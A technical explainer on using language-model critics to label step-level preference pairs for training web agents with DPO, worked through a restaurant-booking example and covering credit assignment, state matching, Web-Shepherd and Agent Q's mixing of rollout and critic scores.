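# Language-model critics as labellers of preference pairs for training AI agents: where they help and where they mislead

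## Background: why agents are trained on judged steps

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions in an environment such as a website, a phone or a code base. Developers often improve these agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The score usually comes only at the end, sometimes after dozens of actions. To give earlier feedback, developers can have another language model, the critic, judge individual steps, and then train the agent on pairs of actions in which one is better than the other.

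Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from tool-using models in *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*. A tool-using model calls a function when prompted to, while an agent plans, chooses its own tools and initiates actions. This makes agents harder to train, because one request sets off a long chain of decisions.

### A booking that fails at step six

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday 19 June at 7 p.m. The agent opens the booking site, searches for the restaurant, opens its page, presses the reservation button and sets the party size to four. At step six it picks Friday 12 June. It then chooses 7 p.m., enters the user's name, enters a phone number and confirms. The site accepts the booking. A checker compares it with the request, finds the wrong date and returns a score of 0.

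Each of the ten moves is a step, meaning one action and any reasoning the agent writes before it. The whole sequence is a trajectory, and the final 0 is the outcome reward. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) defines the state before a step as the history of observations and actions up to that point. It defines the policy, which training changes, as the rule that gives each possible action a probability in that state.

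Nine of the ten steps were sound, assuming the confirmation page does not repeat the date and so gave the agent no chance to catch the error at step ten. The score of 0 does not identify step six as the mistake. Working out which steps caused a success or failure is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as runs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If the reward covers only the whole run, a wrong tool call at turn three gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

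Zhang also defines credit exactly. Starting from the state just before step six, the agent finishes the task many times after picking 12 June and many times after a reference action, such as picking 19 June, with the same policy and checker. The credit of picking 12 June is the average final reward after that choice minus the average after the reference action. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time from the wrong date, because it occasionally notices and goes back, and 80% of the time from the right one, the credit is −0.75. A different reference action or a different policy for the remaining steps would define a different quantity. The comparison also requires restoring the website itself to its earlier condition, which feeding the old text back to the model does not do.

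### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method for training on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. For agents, a state replaces the prompt and actions replace the answers, so a preference pair is a triple (s, a⁺, a⁻) of a state, a chosen action and a rejected action. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses exactly this form. In the booking, s is the history up to the open date picker, a⁺ is picking 19 June and a⁻ is picking 12 June.

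The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β · (r⁺ − r⁻) )

with r⁺ = log( π(a⁺|s) / π₀(a⁺|s) ) and r⁻ = log( π(a⁻|s) / π₀(a⁻|s) ).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the model being trained gives to action a in state s. The reference model π₀ is usually a frozen copy of the same model from before this stage of training. Each r is a log-probability ratio, which is positive if training has made the action more likely and negative if less likely. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how heavily a given departure from the reference model is weighted. Training minimises the average of L over all pairs.

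Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula from a standard objective, which is to maximise the reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Under the best policy for that objective, π(a|s) is proportional to π₀(a|s) multiplied by the exponential of reward/β. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the state. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers one option to another is σ of the difference in their rewards. The state term is the same for two actions taken in the same state, so it cancels out of the difference. This is why the two actions in a step pair need to share a state.

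Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, the model equals its reference, so both log ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training then moves the log ratios to +0.5 for 19 June and −0.5 for 12 June, making the right date about 1.65 times as likely as before and the wrong one about 0.61 times as likely. The difference between the log ratios is 1.0, and multiplying it by β gives 0.1. σ(0.1) is about 0.525, so the loss is about 0.644, a small fall for a considerable change in behaviour. With β = 0.5, the value Li and colleagues used, the same change would reduce the loss to 0.474.

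The loss depends only on the gap between the ratios, so −0.5 and −1.5 also give 0.644, although both actions have then become less likely. The loss also has no term for whether the label is right. If the critic had marked 12 June as the better choice, the model in the example would have a loss of 0.744, and the next update would push it towards the wrong date. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update gives a pair more weight the more the model's current ordering disagrees with the label. A false label therefore pushes a policy that has learned the right date harder than one that has learned nothing.

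### Whole trajectories against single steps

The simplest way to apply DPO to agents is to pair whole runs. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called ETO, which uses a successful expert run as the chosen item and the agent's own failed run as the rejected one. The log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps. An update that lowers the log-probability of the failed booking therefore applies the same weight to all ten steps, making the nine sound steps less likely along with the bad one.

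The problem is smaller where the two runs match word for word from the start, because their terms cancel there. But two runs seldom use the same words, since agents write out reasoning before they act. After step six, the terms don't cancel even if the words match, because the states differ.

ETO is crude, but it improved Llama-2-7B-Chat as an agent. The average reward rose from 63.1 to 67.4 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unseen variations of ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Expert trajectories on these tasks were short, averaging 5 to 14 turns. When Li and colleagues ran ETO for several rounds on the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web search and other tools, the agent improved at first but was worse than its starting model by round three. They attribute the decline to ETO penalising sound steps, which is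 plausible, though the experiment does not isolate that cause.

*TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from web agents. It merged identical page states from different attempts and examined the labels that actions had received from trajectory outcomes. It reports label conflicts, where an action counts as correct in one attempt and incorrect in another, at a rate of 38.71% on Online-Mind2Web and 26.95% on a set of Chinese shopping tasks. It then compared outcome labels with step labels using the same training method, KTO, which learns from single good or bad examples rather than pairs. Step labels raised success from 27.1% to 34.4% on Online-Mind2Web and from 72.9% to 77.6% on the shopping tasks. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks, but the shopping set has only 50, so the gain there amounts to two or three tasks.

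*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, reports that pairing whole runs lowers success rate by about 6.5% and attributes this figure to TGPO. TGPO did beat a DPO baseline by 6.5 points on the shopping tasks (78.6% against 72.1%), but that baseline already used step labels, so the KTO comparison is the relevant one.

Step pairs do not always work better than pairs of whole runs, and a finer label helps only as far as it is correct. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared ETO, which pairs whole runs, with IPR, which builds its pairs at single decision points. The two methods averaged 63.5 and 63.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. However, IPR is only partly a step-level method, since each of its pairs compares everything from the decision point to the end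 of the run. The result of Li and colleagues casts more doubt on critics. On 103 GAIA questions, step pairs labelled by a prompted critic, with no check on the labels, scored 38.9%, the same as ETO, from a starting point of 35.9%.

Some behaviour is also hard to judge one step at a time. Gao and colleagues give the example of fetching an apple from a fridge, where walking over, opening the door and taking the apple have a value together that no single action shows. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) keeps trajectory-level DPO for tasks in which step rewards are hard to define, but acknowledges that this supervision is coarse. In *AdaStep*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine the two levels. They start from the trajectory signal and adjust it by a step-level estimate, which they shrink when the variation in returns comes mostly from what happened after the step. According to them, the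 step estimates are often unreliable, so whether to judge steps or whole trajectories remains an open question.

### Where step labels come from

People are the obvious source of labels. An annotator can label the whole booking by glancing at the confirmation, but labelling its steps requires going through ten pages and ten decisions. Chen and colleagues say that step labels often cost more than ten times as much as trajectory labels, but they give no measurement or source for the figure. The order of magnitude is believable for runs of ten steps or more.

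Monte Carlo rollouts label a step without an annotator. The policy continues from that step several times, and the share of successful runs becomes the label. For the ten-step booking, five rollouts from each step take 225 further actions, because nine steps remain after the first, eight after the second and so on, which adds up to 45 steps, each run five times. The labels are still rough, with a standard error of about 0.22 for a step whose true success rate is one half. The method also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, and on a live site every rollout that reaches step ten makes a real booking.

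A critic needs no rollouts. It reads the state and the action and judges the step in one model call. Li and colleagues put the critic's scoring for one round at about 141 million tokens over 123,000 tasks, or roughly 1,150 tokens per task. Sampling expert runs for ETO took about 212 million. Their runs were short, averaging 1,381 tokens, and token use grows faster than run length if the critic rereads the full history at every step.

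Critics can also be wrong. Zhang treats critics and judges as proxies for credit until someone calibrates them against rollouts or deliberate changes of action. He also proves that when something outside the text affects the result, a record of text, action and outcome may not be enough to determine even whether a step's credit is positive or negative. In the booking, that hidden factor might be whether the date picker registered the click.

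### From chat answers to agent steps

Using models to supply preferences began with chat assistants. In December 2022, Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI described training an assistant to be harmless using a language model's comparisons of answer pairs, instead of human comparisons. The model judged the answers against written principles. Anthropic called this second stage of its method reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Rafailov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that humans contributed only a text rubric to the labels in this line of work. The same year, Google researchers reported that AI preferences could match human ones for training models to summarise. In January 2024, Meta's paper on self-rewarding language models described a method without a separate judge. One model wrote several answers, scored them itself and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO, over successive rounds.

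All of these judged finished answers, which a judge can read from beginning to end. An agent's action is harder to judge because its consequences have not happened yet. Agent Q, a web agent from 2024, used a language model to rank candidate actions during a task. Later methods also judge steps after the run. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes one such method, HCAPO, where a language model reviews a completed attempt and uses hindsight to revise the estimated value of each step.

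### Critic, trajectory judge and process reward model

A trajectory judge is a language model that reads a whole attempt and returns one verdict. It does the job of an outcome reward model, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines as a function that maps a problem and a complete solution to a score. Such a judge can be used when there is no checker, and it might well detect the wrong date. But its "fail" would still apply to all ten steps, as the checker's 0 does.

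A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, given the problem and the steps before it. A critic fits that definition, and the literature uses the term loosely. Li and colleagues use "PRM" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, prompted with a scoring rubric. Choudhury trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to predict success rates, using 10,000 trajectories per round. A prompted critic can be used without further training and can explain its verdicts, but every verdict requires a call to a large model. A trained PRM can be small and take little compute to run, but it needs labels first. It also becomes outdated as the policy moves away from the runs it was trained on, so Choudhury trains a new one each round.

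Step scores also differ in what they measure. Liu and colleagues distinguish a step's value, its expected contribution to the final result, from its correctness, whether it is right in its place. Step seven of the booking, choosing 7 p.m., is correct because the user asked for that time. Its value is close to zero, though, because the date is already wrong and the agent seldom goes back. Monte Carlo labelling would mark the step as a failure, and so would a critic prompted to estimate the chance of success. A critic prompted to check whether the action follows the request would pass it. Whether steps seven to ten count as good or bad examples therefore depends on the critic's instructions.

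## Choosing the actions to compare and asking the critic

A preference pair needs two actions for the same situation, but each step of a recorded run contains only one, so the second has to come from another source. The DPO loss assumes that both actions respond to the same situation, and pairing actions from different situations can also teach the model the wrong thing. Suppose a critic approves "pick 19 June" on the date page and rejects "press confirm" on the last page. The verdicts may differ because of the pages, and a model trained on the pair could learn to press confirm less often.

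"The same state" is hard to define. The agent acts on a prompt that contains the request, some record of earlier steps and the current page, which shows only part of the website's state. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) separates temporary state, such as scroll position and open tabs, from persistent state, such as cookies and data on the server. The agent sees little of the persistent state. Two steps can therefore share a page even though the agent reached it by different routes or the server holds different data.

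### Finding a second action

Sampling the policy several times from one prompt takes the least work. The actions then all share exactly the same state, and nobody has to execute the alternatives. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, drew 20 outputs at each step and kept the most frequent distinct actions. However, a confident policy proposes the same click over and over. Dihan and colleagues addressed this by varying the prompt for each candidate, for example by changing how much history it included, and by merging candidates with the same effect. On 155 web tasks, these two changes raised success from 52.9% to 54.8%, a gain of three tasks. Varying the prompt creates a small problem for training, because the two actions in a pair no longer come from exactly the same prompt.

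Sampling also can't supply an action that the policy never proposes. If the agent always picks 12 June, no number of samples will contain 19 June. A stronger model can supply the missing action, as the expert model does in Critical Step Optimization. Verma (2026) explains in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that DPO allows this because it learns from fixed pairs, whereas on-policy reinforcement learning assumes that the policy generated its own attempts. Verma adds that developers must rewrite the stronger model's actions in the policy's own tool-call format, or the policy trains on text it will never produce. If every chosen action comes from the stronger model and every rejected one from the policy, wording alone is enough to tell them apart, and the policy can lower the loss just by copying the stronger model's wording.

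Sometimes a human demonstration supplies the good action, and the pair only needs a plausible mistake to go with it. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, examined the training pairs of WebArbiter, an earlier critic for web agents. The rejected actions in those pairs were sampled from several models. Only 24.19% of the pairs had two actions of the same type that both targeted elements on the page. Many of the others paired a valid click with a click on something that did not exist. A critic can judge those pairs correctly by spotting the invalid click, without understanding the task.

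Peng and colleagues instead built a graph of page elements from 854 successful runs on 50 websites and used it to propose wrong elements that are easy to confuse with the right one. In one example, which closely resembles the failed booking, the rejected action clicks 25 February on an airline's calendar where the demonstration clicked 28 January. The share of realistic pairs rose to 74.60%, and critics trained on the new data did better on average across six base models. But the calendar example comes from a rule that picks elements close together on the page, which supplied only 223 of the 9,821 pairs. Two other rules supplied 92%, one by picking elements with similar text and the other by picking elements that lead away from the goal.

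A different element can sometimes also be correct, so Peng and colleagues had a strong model judge each pair five times. They discarded a pair only if the model contradicted the intended label all five times, which removed 179 of 10,000 pairs. The 98.21% pass rate does not measure label accuracy, because a pair stayed in even if the model contradicted its label four times out of five.

All of these methods compare actions before their consequences are known. Methods that branch in a search tree, such as Agent Q, execute each alternative and return to the branching point before trying the next, so a critic or checker can also assess the consequences. *TSBPO* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods that build comparisons from existing rollouts.

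Returning to the fork is the hard part on a real website. Dihan and colleagues load the nearest earlier page that can be reliably restored from its URL, then replay the remaining actions in a second browser tab. Before each action they compare the tab with a stored snapshot, and they abandon the replay if the two differ. Once an action has changed data on the server, they treat every earlier state as lost and restart the tree from the current page. These precautions matter. Adding plain tree search to their agent lowered success from 54.8% to 51.6%, while the full system reached 60.0%.

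### Matching states across logged attempts

Developers who already have many recorded attempts can look for places where two attempts reached the same page and then took different actions. This requires no new actions, and the agent actually took both of the actions being compared. Verma gives a short program for finding these places. Its input is a set of runs in which a guardrail, a checker that watches the agent, has marked every step PASS or FAIL. Each record also contains the goal, the web address and a hash of the page. A hash is a short value computed from content, so identical content gives an identical hash and any change almost certainly gives a different one.

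The program puts all steps with the same address, hash and goal into one group. Within each group it pairs every passing action with every failing one. In Verma's example, the goal requires a form's priority field to be High. One attempt sets it to High and passes, another sets it to Low and fails, and the pair teaches the model to prefer High on that page for that goal. In the booking example, the program would likewise pair picking 19 June with picking 12 June at the open date picker.

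Pairing every passing step in a group with every failing one turns six passing and four failing steps into 24 pairs, many of them nearly identical. Pairs from a page that every attempt visits can dominate the training set unless someone limits the number of pairs per group. Verma's chapter reports no training result for the program, so the case for it depends on the general argument for step-level pairs.

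The weak point is the key used to group steps. Verma describes the shared prompt as the screenshot, the page structure and the goal, which leaves out the history. Suppose three attempts reach the final booking page, which does not repeat the date. Attempt A has the right date and confirms, and the checker, which reads the history, passes it. Attempt B has the wrong date and confirms, which fails. Attempt C also has the wrong date but goes back to fix it, which passes. All three steps have the same address, hash and goal, so the program pairs C's "go back" as the chosen action with B's "confirm" as the rejected one. The prompt doesn't indicate that going back makes sense only when the date is wrong, so an agent trained on this pair could start abandoning correct bookings.

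A page hash can miss other differences as well:

- **Form entries.** Browsers keep the current value of an ordinary form field outside the page's markup. If the hash covers only the markup, a party of two and a party of four look the same.
- **Server data.** The account may already hold a reservation for that evening, or the last table may have gone since the page loaded.
- **Images and embedded frames.** A hash of the page structure does not cover what a picture shows, and it may not cover a calendar that another site supplies.

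He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured the effect of ignoring history when grouping actions. They studied methods that score an action by how much better its attempt turned out than others in the same group. These methods use no critic, but they have the same grouping problem. Scores from groups that matched only on the current state were noticeably biased relative to scores from groups that matched on both the current state and the recorded history, although less so than scores from whole attempts.

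Keeping only the perfect matches is impractical because He and colleagues found few such steps, and the groups were small. Their method instead combines several groups for each step, from groups that match only on the current state to groups that also match on the preceding states, and gives longer matches more weight. Someone building preference pairs could add the last few actions and the current form values to Verma's key. That would have separated attempt A from attempts B and C, but it would also produce fewer pairs.

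Hashes also err in the other direction. A rotating advert or a fresh session code changes the hash although the decision is the same, and a usable pair disappears. Researchers have tried several looser keys:

- *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) groups identical states across attempts at one task, which works well in simulators such as WebShop, where states recur exactly.
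- Chen and colleagues first standardise the web address. They then require either the same sequence of effective actions since the address last changed or identical screenshot hashes.
- *STAPO* (2026) uses exact matches for structured observations and text similarity for free text.
- *Reason in Chains, Learn in Trees* (2026) compares the policy's action probabilities in two states and merges the states if the probabilities are close.

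The last of these handles adverts well, since an advert rarely changes what the agent does next. But a policy that ignores the party size will act the same way for two guests as for four, so the method would merge the states that the agent most needs to learn to tell apart.

### Forms of judgement

The critic can judge the candidates in several ways. The table shows how many calls each way takes for five candidates in one state, with one sample per question.

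| Form | What it yields | Critic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | One yes-or-no verdict per action | 5 |
| Rubric score | A grade per action, such as 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Head-to-head choice | The better of two actions | 10 for all pairs, 20 in both orders |
| Repeated ranking | A full order, by picking the best, removing it and asking again | 4 |
| Checklist | Progress on each subgoal | 5, plus 1 per task to write the list |

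Pass-or-fail verdicts suit logs, because each verdict covers a single action and a program can combine them later. They produce a preference pair only when one action passes and another fails, so a critic that passes everything or fails everything yields no pairs. They also don't record how good or bad an action is, so a harmless detour and a wrong payment both count as failures.

A rubric score can separate two acceptable actions, but the same grade may mean different things on different pages, and many actions tie. Kim and colleagues compared a five-point scale with three classes (helpful, neutral, not helpful), averaging five samples each time. The critic had to find the one right action among five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, GPT-4o found the right action in 37.7% of steps with the five-point scale and 20.3% with the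 three classes. With Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, the three classes had higher step accuracy on two of the four test sets, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the finer scale is consistently better.

A head-to-head choice matches the form of the training data because each call gives one preference pair. Peng and colleagues have their critic write a short comparison and then give the number of the better action. The critic must name a winner even when both actions are bad. If it compares 5 June with 12 June and both dates are wrong, it will still choose one, and the agent then trains towards a wrong date. The order and length of the answers can also sway the choice. Repeated ranking needs fewer calls than comparing every pair head to head, but it also can't show that every candidate is bad. An early mistake persists because the critic never reconsiders an action it has removed.

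A checklist breaks the broad question of whether an action helps into several narrower ones, so the critic can give partial credit and an explanation for each item. The main danger is that the list is wrong, which distorts every later verdict on that task. Vague items cause a less noticeable failure. If the item is "choose a date", the critic gives 12 June and 19 June equal credit, but it can distinguish them if the item is "choose Friday 19 June".

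Chen and colleagues ask a vision-language model only whether the action changed the page as expected, which is worth one point. Fixed rules add a point for valid format and subtract one for going round in a circle. A progress term, computed from the tree of recorded attempts, measures how direct the path to the goal is. The model's narrow question is easier to answer than a request for an overall judgement, but clicking 12 June, the wrong date, also changes the page as expected, so any penalty for that mistake has to come from the progress term.

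### Web-Shepherd

Kim and colleagues published Web-Shepherd, a critic trained for web agents, with its data and benchmark. After a three-hour training session, annotators wrote tasks at three levels of difficulty for 50 websites and recorded themselves carrying them out. Reviewers discarded 15% of the data, leaving 851 tasks. The recorded actions became the chosen actions in the preference pairs. The recordings contained no reasoning, so Qwen-2.5-VL-72B later wrote a reason for each action, using the page that the action led to as context.

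For the rejected actions, Kim and colleagues sampled candidates from several models and kept up to five per step that differed from the human's action. Some of these were also good actions, such as typing straight into a search box instead of clicking on it first. They used rules to remove the obvious cases, but acknowledge that the rules can't guarantee that every remaining action is wrong. This left 9,473 chosen and 30,960 rejected actions. Kim and colleagues describe the dataset as having 40,000 preference pairs, but that is roughly the total number of actions. If each rejected action forms one pair with its chosen counterpart, there are about 31,000 pairs.

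To write each checklist, GPT-4o read the task and the human's run, then produced a brief analysis followed by the subgoals. Most tasks had three to five subgoals. Kim and colleagues kept these coarse so that an agent would not be penalised for doing things in a different order. For example, applying two filters counts as one subgoal. Checklists for other instructions brought the total to about 3,600. The finished critic writes its own checklist from the user's request and the starting address, without a human run.

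At each step, the critic writes feedback and then marks every item Yes, In Progress or No. The score for an action a on page o is

r(o, a) = (1/L) · Σ [ P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In Progress) ]

where L is the number of items, the sum runs over the items, and P is the probability that the critic gives to each answer. The final score averages this over five sampled responses. With four items at probabilities of Yes of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and a probability of In Progress of 0.6 on the third alone, the score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.525.

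With a single response, the 8-billion-parameter critic found the right action in 67.4% of steps using its written answers and 79.2% using its probabilities. Averaging five responses raised these figures to 82.9% and 86.1%. Most of the improvement from 67.4% to 86.1% therefore came without extra calls, though using probabilities requires a model that exposes them.

The benchmark, WebRewardBench, has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Each step has one right action and four wrong ones. Step accuracy is the share of steps in which the right action gets the highest score. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which this happens at every step. The table gives both for critics that received the same reference checklist. The middle column is step accuracy raised to the power of 3.5, the average number of steps per task.

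| Test set | Web-Shepherd 8B, step | Expected over 3.5 steps | Web-Shepherd 8B, trajectory | GPT-4o, step | GPT-4o, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, new tasks | 82.4% | 51% | 57.5% | 46.5% | 7.5% |
| Mind2Web, new websites | 80.4% | 47% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% |
| Mind2Web, new domains | 85.9% | 59% | 61.2% | 51.3% | 11.6% |
| WebArena | 95.7% | 86% | 85.0% | 53.6% | 15.0% |

Trajectory accuracy is well below step accuracy, and the compounding of step errors explains nearly all of the gap. If its errors are independent, a critic that is right on 80% of steps gets two in a row right 64% of the time and three in a row 51% of the time. The results on Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, are slightly better than independent errors would give, as one would expect if errors cluster in the harder tasks. The WebArena set has 69 steps and, judging by the percentages,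 20 tasks, so three wrong steps in three different tasks account for the fall from 95.7% step accuracy to 85% trajectory accuracy.

Longer tasks would widen the gap. At 95.7% per step, the critic would get all ten steps of the booking right about 64% of the time, and at 80% only about 11%. The gap matters most when the critic chooses every action during a run. When the critic labels training pairs, each pair enters the loss separately, so one bad label doesn't invalidate the other nine, and step accuracy is more relevant than whole-task accuracy.

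In the paper's headline comparison, Web-Shepherd scored 85.0% and GPT-4o-mini 5.0%, but only Web-Shepherd had a checklist. With the reference checklist, GPT-4o-mini reached 15.0%, and its step accuracy on WebArena rose from 5.8% to 39.1%. The checklist helped prompted critics in nearly every test, so developers can get part of the benefit without training a critic. When Web-Shepherd wrote its own checklists, its trajectory accuracy fell to between 38.5% and 50.0% on Mind2Web and to 80.0% on WebArena.

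Kim and colleagues also let critics pick among an agent's candidate actions on 165 WebArena tasks. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 23.64% of the tasks without a critic. When it acted as its own critic, it succeeded on 15.75% without a checklist and 24.24% with one. With the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd as critic, it succeeded on 34.55%. GPT-4o, a stronger agent, fell from 31.52% to 26.67% when GPT-4o-mini judged its actions using a checklist, but rose to 39.39% with Web-Shepherd. In these tests, the critics only chose actions at run time. Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning with the critic to future work, so the results don't establish how much an agent would improve by training on the critic's labels.

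The critic made three kinds of mistake most often. It misjudged an action's result, for example giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the button the agent needed. It misread the current page and approved actions the agent had already taken. It also invented checklist items, such as a filter the website did not have.

### What the critic sees

The first two kinds of mistake depend partly on what the critic's prompt contains. Kim and colleagues included the request, the earlier steps, the web address, a text description of the page, the agent's reasoning and the proposed action. Some versions of the prompt also included a screenshot.

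Including the history lets a critic detect repetition and recognise an earlier error, but the prompt grows with every step. Adding screenshots often made the critic's judgements worse. On WebArena, with the reference checklist, GPT-4o's step accuracy fell from 53.6% with text alone to 37.7% with text and a screenshot. These results come from models available in 2025, and current ones may read screenshots better. Testing prompts with and without screenshots on a few hundred labelled steps before choosing takes little effort.

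Whether to include the agent's reasoning with each action is more contentious. The reasoning can explain an action that looks pointless by itself, such as scrolling down to find next month's dates. But its style can also reveal which model wrote the action, and Peng and colleagues leave reasoning out of their pairs because of such stylistic cues. Web-Shepherd's training data may have this problem, because one model wrote all the reasons for the chosen actions after seeing the result. When most actions are clicks with an obvious purpose, it is safer to omit the reasoning.

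Seeing the next page would help a critic avoid errors about an action's consequences. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tested a way to provide this without executing the actions. A separate model predicted the next page for each candidate action, and a critic that received the predictions ranked actions more accurately than the same kind of critic without them. Logged attempts contain the real next page only for the action the agent took, so a critic that compares this action with an unexecuted alternative should see predictions for both or for neither. Showing the critic the final result of the run can lead it to judge the outcome instead of the step.

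For the booking, a pass-or-fail prompt could read as follows:

> Judge one proposed action by a web agent.
>
> **Request:** Book a table for four on Friday 19 June at 7 p.m.
>
> **Steps so far:** Opened the booking site, searched for the restaurant, opened its page, pressed "Reserve", set the party size to 4.
>
> **Current page:** The date picker is open and shows June. The 5th, 12th, 19th and 26th are available.
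>
> **Proposed action:** Click "12".
>
> Does this action follow the request, given the current page? Accept any reasonable route to the goal. Do not guess whether the whole task will succeed. First name the detail in the request or on the page that decides your answer. Then answer PASS, FAIL or UNSURE.

A correct verdict would be "The request is for 19 June, and the action selects 12 June. FAIL." The same prompt with "Click '19'" as the action should return PASS, and the two actions then form a pair with the same state. Asking the critic for the deciding detail first lets a reviewer check that detail against the page. The critic can answer UNSURE when the page doesn't show enough to decide, and whoever builds the pairs can leave those steps out.

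## Turning judgements into preference pairs and training on them

A critic's verdicts are enough to build a preference pair, but if the agent can continue from each action, developers can also count how often it succeeds. These two sources of evidence about the same step sometimes disagree. Agent Q, a web agent from August 2024, combined them. Its models are old, so its success rates don't show what current agents can do, but it is still a useful case because its developers reported results both with and without the critic in the labels.

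### How Agent Q labels an action

In *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), the policy proposes K actions at each state and a critic ranks them. The critic and the policy start from the same base model, but the critic's weights stay frozen while the policy trains.

The success rates come from Monte Carlo tree search, which treats each state as a node and each action as a branch. The search picks a branch, runs the agent until the task ends, and adds the result to a running average for every action on the path. This average is the action's rollout value. The search returns most often to branches with high averages but also explores branches it has rarely tried. Researchers had already used this kind of search to build step pairs for mathematics. Liu and colleagues describe one such method, MCTS-DPO, which paired high-value steps with low-value ones and based those values on the model's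 evaluation of its own work.

Agent Q mixes the two sources in a weighted average:

Q = α · (rollout value) + (1 − α) · (critic value)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the critic has no influence on the labels, and at 0 it alone determines them. Two actions from the same state become a preference pair if their Q values differ by more than a threshold, and the action with the higher value is the chosen one. The policy then trains on the pairs with DPO. Putta and colleagues don't report their values for α, the threshold, K or β, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

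### One useful pair and one harmful pair

Suppose the date picker in the restaurant booking is open on June, and the policy proposes three actions. Action A turns to the July page, so the agent then has to return to June. Action B clicks 19 June, the right date, and action C clicks 12 June. With two rollouts from each action, the rollout values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Two rollouts per action are too few to show that B is better than the detour in A.

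In this example, α is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2. The critic produces a ranking but the formula requires numbers, so we assume for this example that the top action scores 1, the middle one 0.5 and the last one 0. The table shows the results for a critic that ranks the actions sensibly and for one that ranks them badly.

| Action | Rollout value | Good critic | Mixed Q | Bad critic | Mixed Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
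| A (turn to July) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B (click 19 June) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C (click 12 June) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Rollouts alone would produce only two pairs, A over C and B over C, because A and B have tied outcomes. The good critic keeps both pairs and adds B over A, with a gap of 0.25. This added pair teaches the agent to click the right date directly.

The bad critic produces the pair C over B, also with a gap of 0.25, so the agent trains towards the wrong date even though C failed in both rollouts and B succeeded in one. The same ranking also adds the pair A over B, which the rollouts don't support, and removes the correct pair A over C, because A and C now have equal Q values.

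A larger α limits both the damage and the benefit. In this example, the harmful pair disappears once α reaches about 0.53, and the useful pair disappears at 0.6. Setting α to 0.55 would therefore keep the good pair from the good critic and avoid C over B from the bad one. But the range of α that works depends on the rollout values. If B had succeeded in one rollout out of four, its rollout value would be 0.25, and the bad critic would again produce C over B at an α of 0.55. Any α that lets a critic break ties also lets it reverse the rollouts' ranking in some cases.

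The developer can do part of that job with a separate rule that discards any pair the critic and the rollouts rank in opposite orders, whatever the mixed values are. This rule removes C over B but not A over B, because the rollouts are tied on that pair and so don't contradict the critic.

A ranking also can't show that all the actions are about equally good. When ranks are converted to the scores used here, the top and bottom actions always differ by 1 in critic value, which adds 0.5 to the gap in Q. So if three harmless actions have the same rollout value, the critic's first and last choices still form a preference pair, with the first as the chosen action. A critic that grades each action separately could give all three the same score and produce no pair.

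### Choosing the threshold

The threshold is meant to exclude pairs whose order is due to chance, but how well it does this depends on the number of rollouts. Suppose two equally good actions each lead to success half the time, the critic scores both the same, α stays at 0.5 and the threshold stays at 0.2. With two rollouts from each action, the Q values differ by more than the threshold 62.5% of the time, and each of those differences would create a meaningless pair. This falls to about 11% with five rollouts and under 1% with twenty.

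Tree search makes this harder because it spreads its rollouts unevenly. An action that fails on its first attempt may get few more, so the actions most likely to be labelled as rejected are also the ones with the least evidence. A fixed α gives the average of two rollouts the same weight as the average of twenty. Letting α rise with the number of rollouts would be more sensible, because the critic would then have the most influence on actions with the fewest rollouts.

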